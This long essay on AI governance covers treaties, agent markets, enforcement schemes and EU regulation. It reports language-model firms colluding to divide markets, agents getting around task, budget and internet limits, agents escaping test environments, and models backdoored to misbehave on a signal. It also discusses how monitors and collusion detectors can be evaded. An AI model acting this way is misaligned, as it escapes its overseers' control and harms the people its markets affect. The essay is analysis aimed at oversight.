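In *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, Ruthenis compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often and understand each other better. When one learns what the tribe has offered its rival, it can make the rival a better offer, and the two powers end up dividing the territory. Superintelligent systems might likewise negotiate too fast for people to follow, or inspect one another's code to confirm that a promise was genuine. People could not take part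 on equal terms, so the systems could leave them out even without liking one another.

This pattern has exceptions. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept considerable independence for about 60 years after 1701 by staying largely neutral between the French and the British. They controlled land and trade that both empires wanted, and they lost much of their leverage when Britain defeated France in North America. Several rival AI systems might protect people in the same way, but only while people controlled something the systems needed, such as electricity or legal title to land.

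### Four ways to organize power

The table compares four arrangements. A leading coalition here means a group of countries that is ahead of the rest but does not rule them. If it became too strong for anyone to challenge, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Global authority | Arms races, and countries that refuse to join a necessary ban | A tyranny or mistake that no outsider can correct |
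| Leading coalition | A reckless race among its members, who may be far enough ahead to take precautions | Excluded powers that race to catch up or strike first, and members that abuse their lead |
| Binding treaties among rivals | The particular dangers that the rivals agree to limit | Secret cheating, withdrawal, and harm from anything the treaty leaves out |
| Open competition | Permanent rule by one power | Races that nobody can stop, ruined shared resources, and the loss of whatever doesn't help anyone compete |

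Under a treaty, the rivals keep their own governments, armies and companies but agree to binding limits on a few matters. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they could not agree on inspections. Almost a decade later the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a ban on biological weapons that included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program.

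### Why rivals cheat, and what inspection changes

Suppose two countries agree to limit a dangerous kind of AI development. The table shows what the first country gains in each case, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Country breaks the limit | 5 | 1 |

Each country would rather they both kept the limit than both broke it. But each gains by breaking it, whatever the other does, so neither has much reason to trust an unenforced promise.

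Now suppose that inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to respond, which leaves both with 1. A country that expects its rival to keep the limit can expect to gain 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, from cheating. Keeping the limit pays when

3 ≥ 5 − 4d

which is true when d is at least one-half. If sanctions cost a cheat another 4, inspectors need to catch only one in four.

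Inspections have to be more reliable when there is more to gain from cheating. If secretly breaking the limit were worth 21 instead of 5, inspectors without sanctions would need to catch 90 percent of cheats, and if it were worth 201, they would need to catch 99 percent. A treaty is therefore harder to enforce when a short lead could bring lasting dominance than when it would bring only slightly higher profits.

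Inspection alone doesn't guarantee that the countries will start cooperating. In this example, a country that expects its rival to break the limit still does best by breaking it too. Each country needs assurance that the other will join, and the order in which they act can matter. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

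Countries can also disagree about which limit to adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares this to two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. A country leading in AI might propose freezing everyone's computing power at current levels, while one that is behind might want equal limits. Either proposal might be better for both countries than a race, but they could still fail to agree on one.

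### When AI would help, and when it would not

AI could make inspection cheaper by searching satellite images and trade records for hidden facilities. It might also make inspection less intrusive. An AI inspector could read a company's secret files, report only whether the company had kept the limit, and then be deleted. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. Bostrom speculated that advanced minds might someday prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Today's governments can't prove this because they can withdraw from treaties.

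Other features of AI make agreements harder to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but someone can copy a model in minutes and carry it away on a small drive. The large data centers used to train leading models are easier to find because they consume as much electricity as a city. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same results with fewer chips, so a fixed limit on chips gradually weakens. If progress came in sudden jumps, a country might also gain a decisive lead between inspections.

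The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rivals may fight even though a bargain would leave both better off. This can happen because each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or because neither can be sure the other will keep its word later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AI systems. A weaker system that gave up resources to avoid an attack would make the stronger one more dangerous. A treaty between countries faces the same problem if it lets the leader pull further ahead, so it would need to limit the leader's gains as well as the follower's.

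### A ruler or enforceable limits?

Most of these dangers call for enforceable limits rather than a ruler. When only a few states or companies can cause the harm, and others can detect it in time, rivals can monitor one another without giving any of them supreme power. Outsiders can also still correct mistakes, which they could not do under one dominant authority or AI system.

Rival countries can sometimes agree even on taxes, which Bostrom lists among a singleton's powers. In 2021 more than 130 countries supported a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinational companies. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference, so a company gains little by moving there. But under pressure from the United States, the participating countries later exempted American multinationals from much of the system. A limit on automation or AI development could weaken in the same way if the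 strongest country wanted an exception for its own firms.

Bostrom's argument is strongest for a technology that lets almost anyone kill millions. Each country could still police its own territory and let others inspect its efforts, but a single country's refusal might be disastrous. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had partial success without a world government, and only nine states have them. But North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the main treaty against their spread, and it tested a bomb three years later. Although the world has survived a ninth nuclear state, it might not survive if one country let its citizens make a pathogen capable of killing billions.

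## Can rules and markets for AI agents keep them serving people?

A treaty can rely on inspectors because it covers only a few governments. AI agents may make thousands of small deals a minute, so rules for them have to work largely without people. This is easier if each AI system has a narrow job and none is built with long-term goals.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed such an approach, called Comprehensive AI Services. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time" for a specific task. A translation service, for example, returns the finished text and stops.

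Drexler gave the argument in steps in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over, including building better AI. People could then get a new service for almost anything they wanted done. Drexler held that this ability amounts to general intelligence, even if no single system has general goals.

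### How people would divide a large job

Suppose a town needs a new water supply. One service could survey possible wells, a second could draft ten designs, and a third could check them for faults. The council would choose a design, set the budget and decide how much risk of drought to accept. Another service would then schedule the construction. If no existing service could test whether a design would withstand an earthquake, a development service would build one that could. None of these services would need to stay switched on or gather resources after finishing its task.

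But the human decisions take time. Suppose the job has 1,000 tasks that each take a machine one minute, and people must approve the results 20 times, taking a day each time. The tasks take about 17 hours in total, and the approvals take 20 days. A contractor whose AI agent made all the decisions could finish the planning in less than a day, and many customers would pay for that speed. An investor who only wants more money might also prefer an agent that finds its own ways to earn it.

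Drexler expected people to build some agents, but in a talk at EA Global (2018) he said that in his picture agents "are not central, they are products". He doubted that a general agent would offer much that a collection of services could not. He may be right about the quality of the water supply, but his view is less convincing when it comes to the customer's time.

Agents have since spread quickly. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, cites a survey in which 35 percent of enterprises had adopted agentic AI within two years. But registration counts can exaggerate this growth. By Ruan's figures, Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, but only about 90,700 were active during a three-week study. Many business agents have narrow jobs, so they are closer to Drexler's services than to one agent with a long-term plan.

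But agents given narrow jobs may not keep to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents each had one small task and a limited budget, and they got around both limits by passing work to one another. An economy of services therefore also needs rules for how the services interact.

### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose special markets where AI agents would trade under four layers of protection. They cite Drexler as a forerunner of their idea of patchwork AGI.

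| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Reward safe behavior and limit what agents can reach | Fees for harming others, deposits, restricted access |
| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to attack, a working off switch |
| Monitoring | Find new kinds of failure | Live tracking of risks, independent investigators |
| Outside regulation | Enforce responsibility beyond the market | Liability law, insurance, limits on monopoly |

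The layers are most useful if they fail for different reasons. If all four relied on the same AI model to detect danger, one mistake by that model could cause them all to fail, just as banks that share a trading program can fail together.

Some of the proposed rules set prices and leave the choice to the agent. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues would charge a high fee for an entry that is 95 percent redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information, so that the agent pays for the harm it does to others. But someone has to estimate that harm correctly, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful. A second laboratory's test of the same drinking water might look redundant but be worth having.

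### One deal from start to finish

Suppose a bakery's agent wants to hire an unfamiliar freight agent to find a truckload of flour. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, both would work inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment connected to the internet and to banks only through monitored gateways. Before an agent could enter, its owner would have to register it. A directory would link the agent's unforgeable identifier to the owner's legal identity. The directory would also link any helpers the freight agent created to the same owner.

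The freight agent's registered role would determine its permissions. It could ask mills for prices and book trucks, but it could not read the bakery's payroll. The bakery's agent would then check the freight agent's reputation, meaning its record in earlier deals. A dishonest owner might create a thousand agents to praise one another, but each agent's link to a legal identity would make that easier to detect.

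The terms would go into a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. The freight agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Software can confirm when a truck arrived, but not whether someone handled the flour carelessly, so an independent AI judge would decide such questions. A person might also have to approve the purchase before any money left the sandbox.

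Now suppose the flour is contaminated and people fall ill. Investigators could trace the deal through a log that nobody can secretly alter. They might find that the freight agent had hired a second agent, which had relied on a third agent's faulty test report, so no single agent was fully responsible. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law handles a similar problem by holding the firm liable instead of each employee. But these agents might have three different owners, so lawmakers would have to decide who pays. Insurers could compensate the victims, charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without proper controls.

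An overseer might also need to stop the freight agent quickly. The stop would have to reach every task the agent had delegated, or its helpers could keep buying flour from the same mill. The overseer would also need a safe way to restart the agent, since other bakeries might depend on it for flour. For wider disturbances, Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers that can slow or pause trade.

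The less often cheating is caught, the larger the bond must be. If the freight agent can gain $500 by buying untested flour and gets caught one time in ten, the bond must be at least $5,000 to deter it. If it gets caught one time in a hundred, the bond must be at least $50,000. A large company can afford such a deposit more easily than an honest family business can, so a few big owners could come to control a market with weak inspections and high bonds.

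### Rules with an "or else"

Pierucci and colleagues propose a more specific scheme in *Institutional AI*. They doubt that training or written instructions will restrain a capable agent when breaking a rule helps it reach its goal, so they put the rules outside the agents, in a public file called a manifest. Each rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and the consequence if they don't. They consider the consequence to be what distinguishes a rule from a norm.

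The manifest describes a governance graph, a map of the positions an agent can hold and the ways it can move between them. In one version, an agent starts as active and can move to warned, fined and finally suspended. It can also move back toward active by behaving well. Two programs enforce the rules without needing access to an agent's internal reasoning. The Oracle looks for violations in public records, and the Controller applies the penalty.

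Pierucci and colleagues argue that this saves much checking. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together, but designers have to check the graph only once. However, that check covers only the kinds of violation the designers thought of, so a new tactic could require a new rule.

Their proof that agents will comply also has a gap. It requires a penalty larger than what any agent could gain by breaking the rule alone, but collusion takes at least two agents. In the earlier gas station example, a station that raises its price from $6 to $8 by itself loses money, so this test requires no fine. If both stations raise their prices, each gains $4 a day. To deter that, the fine has to be at least $4 divided by the chance of detection, or $16 if the Oracle catches them one day in four.

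### Testing the rules on colluding firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used this broader condition when they tested the scheme in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*. They built on the 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market without exchanging messages. Two firms decide how much to make of each of two products, and each firm can make one product more cheaply than its rival. The price of a product falls as total output rises.

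In the 2024 version, each firm spends $40 to make a unit of its lower-cost product and $50 to make a unit of the other. Each product's price in dollars is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total number of units the firms make of it. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other, the price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it produces 60 units, the price rises to $70, and it earns $1,800 a round.

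Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 trials of each of three arrangements: no rule, a ban on collusion written into the models' instructions, and the full system with an Oracle, a Controller and fines. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three pairings both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different models. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measures how far the firms specialized in and dominated separate products, compared with ordinary competition.

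| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings, but the written ban had no reliable effect. With the ban, two copies of Grok-4 Fast colluded less, while two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Keppo and colleagues had found that instructions against collusion changed GPT-5-mini's pricing, so a ban's effect may depend on its wording and the market.

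Fines started at 35 percent of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to 75 and then 100 percent. In the worked example, dividing the market earns a firm an extra $356, while a 35 percent fine costs it $630. A fine of that size deters the firm only if the Oracle catches it at least 56 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for a 100 percent fine. The threat of fines alone did not make the firms comply. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run.

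An important weakness of this result is that firms could lower their collusion scores without competing harder, because the score measured the same two things the Oracle monitored, specialization and dominance. In the example, each firm could make 30 units of both products. The price would again be $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, more than it would by competing, but the score would be zero. The Oracle might still catch this scheme, because it also checks for firms whose output stays too similar. The lower profits suggest that some of the improvement was real, although the fines also reduced profit.

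The enforced system also sent the firms a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so the comparison does not separate the effect of this advice from that of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a market with two firms leaves out a lot, including contracts and new competitors, and that firms might learn to exploit fixed limits.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for intervention secret and change them over time, because they expect agents to stay just below any known limit. This secrecy conflicts with a fully public manifest, which lets owners and outsiders check that the enforcers are following the rules. Enforcers could compromise by publishing the prohibitions and the size of the fines but keeping secret which deals they will inspect.

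### Dividing power between agents, software and people

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose having agents write many of the rules, ordinary software carry them out, and people judge violations. They worry that outsiders will have no point at which to check the work if the same group of agents plans it, does it and evaluates the result.

Suppose 100 agents with different owners share a limited supply of computing power. The agents propose ways to divide it, debate the proposals and rank them in a vote. The winning rule becomes a smart contract on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. The agents can set budgets and deadlines, but only people can change the basic rules and the standards for judging the agents. An agent must submit a digital fingerprint of its work record before anyone evaluates its task, so that it can't rewrite the record later.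 If an agent cheats, a human panel can freeze it and penalize its owner.

Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will behave well. This could work for Alexander's fish farmers, whose agents could vote to require filters and have the contract enforce the result. But the arrangement would not help a village downstream whose residents own no agents, because even reasonable farmers might vote for a rule that sends the waste there.

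The design also includes a way to detect agents that conspire to vote together. If five agents ranked five options at random, the chance that all their rankings would match is about 1 in 207 million, so identical ballots would stand out. But five copies of one model might agree without conspiring, and conspirators could vary their rankings slightly. Ruan and Zhang accept that small or occasional conspiracies may escape detection.

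Ruan and Zhang also assume that the "clerk" agents that run the debates and turn decisions into code are honest. Ranking every option at once prevents a clerk from choosing the order of votes, but a dishonest clerk could still keep an option off the ballot. They acknowledge that if the human judges fail while most of the agents are hostile, nothing in the design would stop the hostile agents.

The two researchers registered their predictions for an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents. For example, they expect agents under the full system to complete at least eight of ten project milestones, and ungoverned agents to complete fewer than four. A program with fixed rules stands in for the human judges, so the experiment cannot show how well real people would judge. Both researchers work for the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's earlier working paper built a similar design around a NetX digital token.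 These ties are another reason to want an independent test.

The four proposals have reached different stages:

| Proposal | What people have tried | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Many narrow AI products | An economy in which people keep the main decisions |
| Markets for agents | Deposits, insurance and trading halts in human markets | All four layers working together |
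| Institutional AI | Simulated markets with two firms | Enforcement against agents of real companies |
| Separation of powers | No trial with human judges | The division of power among agents, software and people |

### Who watches, and which agents can leave

Human approval works for one truckload of flour but doesn't scale to a busy market. One person would have needed 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July, at one minute each. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable group of agents might also overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. They therefore want software to do much of the monitoring, perhaps with weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones. But they say researchers do not yet understand how safe that is.

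Automated watchers can also share the faults of the agents they watch. Ruan and Zhang consider a model whose developer has secretly trained it to misbehave when it receives a certain signal. If the same model does the work and checks it, the check may be worthless. They recommend using models from several providers. People could then investigate the cases where the checkers disagree, along with a random sample of the rest, since checkers that agree may all be wrong.

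A well-run market also has to keep agents from going elsewhere. Suppose a bakery can hire a certified freight agent for $11 or an uncertified one for $10. If the uncertified agent has a 1 percent chance of causing the bakery a $200 loss, the expected loss is $2, so the certified agent is the better deal. But if the loss falls on customers who eat bad bread, the bakery saves a dollar by leaving the regulated market. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified safety, but this works only when buyers bear the risk or someone makes them pay for the harm.

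Some markets are also hard to regulate. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) points to gaps in the oversight of decentralized finance, in which programs on blockchains replace the services of banks. An agent that can earn and spend money there has less need for a regulated market. But to deliver bread, it still needs flour mills, trucks and ports, whose owners could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Agents that sell only software or advice would be harder to exclude.

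### Whom an orderly market would serve

A market can prevent fraud, collusion and crashes and still let honest, registered agents for data centers outbid a town for its water, leaving residents with none even though every agent kept its contract. Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxes on excessive concentrations of computing power, which might slow such a process, but their market is mainly a way to make collections of agents safe and doesn't by itself give people an income or a vote.

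The controls could also serve the wrong people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company or a group of agents might capture the directory, monitors and emergency stop, then disable them or use them against others. Linking an agent to its legal owner helps investigators find a careless freight company, but it could also help the company's rivals exclude it.

Ruan and Zhang draw on Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, including the principle that most people affected by the rules should have a part in changing them. In her cases, the people who made the rules for a canal also needed its water. In AgentCity, agents make the day-to-day rules, while the people who set up the system control the basic ones. Those basic rules could reserve enough water for every household before any agent could bid, but only if the founders chose to do this or a government required it.

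## Can governments and the public correct course in time?

A government can reserve water for households only if it finds out that they are running short, decides what to do and acts before the wells are dry. A thermostat also detects a change and responds, but it does so automatically. A government acts through agencies, parliaments and courts, which are slower and can ignore the evidence.

### What regulators can see

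Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in 2026 in which their agents escaped from test environments. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In early November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

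A reporting duty covers only what someone at the company has noticed and recognized as an incident, so slow changes are harder to report. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI often contributes to harm much less directly than smoking does. The paper suggests gathering information earlier as well, by registering large training runs, testing models before release and having companies report how customers use them.

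Outside auditors can find problems that a company has missed or would rather keep quiet, but their judgment can depend on who pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

An audit of a model also can't show whether people still have a say in the decisions it helps make. Proposed measures of human influence include the share of popular culture made mainly by people, the complexity of new laws, and AI's role in lobbying. RAND's warning signs, such as how often officials override AI advice, are easier for a single agency to use.

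### One indicator, from data to decision

Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 disability claims a year. An AI system recommends a decision on each claim, and an official accepts or changes it. Once the decisions are final, the agency draws 1,000 cases at random and gives them to experienced staff, who decide them again without seeing the AI's recommendations. The officials don't know which cases the agency will draw, so they can't take special care over those.

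| Result per 1,000 cases | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 20 |
| Errors that officials corrected | 24 | 4 |
| Share of errors corrected | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions that reached claimants | 36 | 16 |

In the first year, officials corrected 40 percent of the errors. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 28 and 52 percent. If the legislature has set a minimum of 60 percent, the agency has clearly missed it. The law might then give the agency 30 days to assign each official fewer cases or stop using the system for refusals. Without a rule set in advance, a minister could receive the same figures and do nothing.

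By the second year, the developer has improved the system and fewer claimants get a wrong decision, but officials now correct a smaller share of the errors. An agency that tracked only accuracy would miss this change. Officials may be paying less attention, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot. The second-year rate is also based on only 20 errors, so the agency would need a larger sample to be sure that the rate had fallen.

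If human judgment makes less difference to accuracy each year, legislators have to decide how much to spend on it. More data would not settle that, because the answer depends on how much people value having a person decide.

### Can AI help the public decide?

Few people have time to attend a meeting about benefit claims, and a meeting of thousands can't easily agree on a text. The Habermas Machine, named after a German philosopher of public debate, is an attempt to solve this problem. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in the journal *Science* in 2024. It works in four steps:

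1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick one.
4. The members criticize that statement, and the system uses their criticism to write a new one.

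More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms.

A 56 percent preference is a small advantage. The main benefit is scale, since software can run 2,000 groups of five at once, whereas 2,000 trained mediators would be hard to find. But someone would still have to combine the groups' 2,000 statements into one, which could hide disagreements between groups.

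The machine also has some control over the agenda, because it writes the drafts and eliminates most of them before anyone sees them. Selecting for predicted approval may favor vague statements, such as "the government should balance costs and benefits," because they offend nobody. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

Telling people that a machine wrote the text may not be enough. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), argues that AI messages can stay persuasive even when people know that AI wrote them. A better safeguard would be to assign groups at random to two models and compare the results. If support for a policy ended at 62 percent with one model and 48 percent with the other, and there were enough groups to rule out chance, the choice of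 model would have moved opinion by 14 points. Organizers could also publish the rejected drafts and let members add their own.

### Binding law and voluntary promises

By December 2026, AI developers faced binding rules in the EU, a New York law about to take effect, and a voluntary accord with the White House.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, fine companies and order them to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord, dated 29 September, has no legal force, names no supervising agency, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

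| | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for developers | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
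| Position in December 2026 | Requests for information | Not yet in effect | First deadlines at the end of the month |

For a company with annual sales of 40 billion, the EU's maximum fine is 1.2 billion, while New York's is less than 4 million. If skipping a safety measure were worth 100 million to this company, New York's fine would not deter it even if the state always caught the violation. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the company expected at least a 1 in 12 chance of having to pay.

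The accord's advantage is speed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, three months after signing, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. They will also "aim" for an independent board committee to review their compliance by then. But the auditor reports to the board, and no agency can penalize a company that ignores the findings. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by law, so companies can't drop them at will.

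Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new federal task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early 2027.

### What the EU counts as systemic risk

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk." A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. The European Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools.

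A voluntary code sets out how developers can comply with the law. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that it can't relax its standard just before a release. CSET criticizes the code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Meta has not, but the law still applies to it.

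In this law, "systemic" refers to large-scale harm that comes from a model. The developer assesses one model at a time, so it would probably miss the risk of ten banks all selling because they use the same model. If a thousand firms replaced their junior staff with a model that had passed every test, the developer would not have broken these rules.

The AI Act may not clearly cover even the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during internal testing and the Act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

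The AI Office also has few staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office has 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

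The AI Act has taken effect in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | Models sold before August 2025 must comply |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Rules for high-risk uses begin |

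The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, which ended in December 2023. Counting the delay for these models from that agreement is therefore fairer, and gives 32 months instead of more than five years.

AI still changed a great deal in that time. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, three years later, was more than 270 times as long. The law leaves details to a code that officials can revise, partly because lawmakers had to write rules for systems that did not yet exist.

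Once a law is in force, the time from an incident to a correction matters more than the time it took to pass the law. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, about three weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules. The Commission sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen dated the specific questions about the incidents to early November, though Bloomberg's sources place them in October. By December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings, possibly in January. If such attacks doubled every four months, just opening a case could take nearly all of the 5.8 months that the earlier example allowed. The companies can act faster, but then the public depends on them to correct themselves.

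The EU can move quickly when a harm is obvious and few voters defend it. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualized images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). By 2 December a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent was in effect, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide sales (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The amendments that introduced this ban also postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which include systems that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Such systems could gradually reduce people's influence, a harm that is harder to see than the images.

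### Slowing the process down

A government that can't act faster can try to slow the harm instead. If the harm doubled every eight months rather than four, the longest workable delay would double too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators make it easier to see what companies are doing, but they don't slow development. The other two proposals require rival companies and governments to agree.

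OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in "Path to Astra." Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts" described a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests.

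These pauses show that companies can stop when they think the danger is serious. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, and competition limits how long a company can wait. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

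Governments could remove some of that pressure by agreeing on limits, but the United States and China have not done so. After a summit in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. A warning from the other side could save days in an emergency, but it would not reduce either country's reason to race. That would take verified limits of the kind that make a treaty work.

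Opponents of a slowdown argue that a country that slows down alone would lose its lead to rivals, and that patients would wait longer for better medicines. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect them from new competitors.

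Restrictions become harder to apply as AI gets cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. A permanent limit on what a model may do would eventually apply to thousands of small developers. But Bernardi and colleagues note that rules covering only the most advanced models at any given time may remain workable, because few companies can afford to build them. This favors slowing the development of the most advanced models over permanently limiting what any model may do, though it doesn't solve the problem of rival countries.

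### Limiting the damage

Bernardi and colleagues recommend preparing society for capabilities that will spread anyway, much as countries build sea walls while they try to cut emissions. They divide the path to harm into development, spread, use, initial harm and wider impact. This preparation, which they call adaptation, begins at the use stage. Avoidance makes a dangerous use less likely, defense keeps the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterward.

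One of their examples is the gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what this could involve, although it used simple software. From 2016 to 2019, the government spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year and demanded money from people whose reported earnings did not match. Someone who had worked for six months and been unemployed for six could receive a demand for money they did not owe.

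| Stage | What Bernardi and colleagues suggest for AI decisions | How it could have applied to Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Restrict automation until trials show that people can trust it | Test the calculation on old cases first |
| Defense | Have people review important decisions, audit them and protect whistleblowers | Have an official check each debt before sending a demand |
| Remedy | Remove harmful systems and share reports of failures | Stop the scheme and refund the money |

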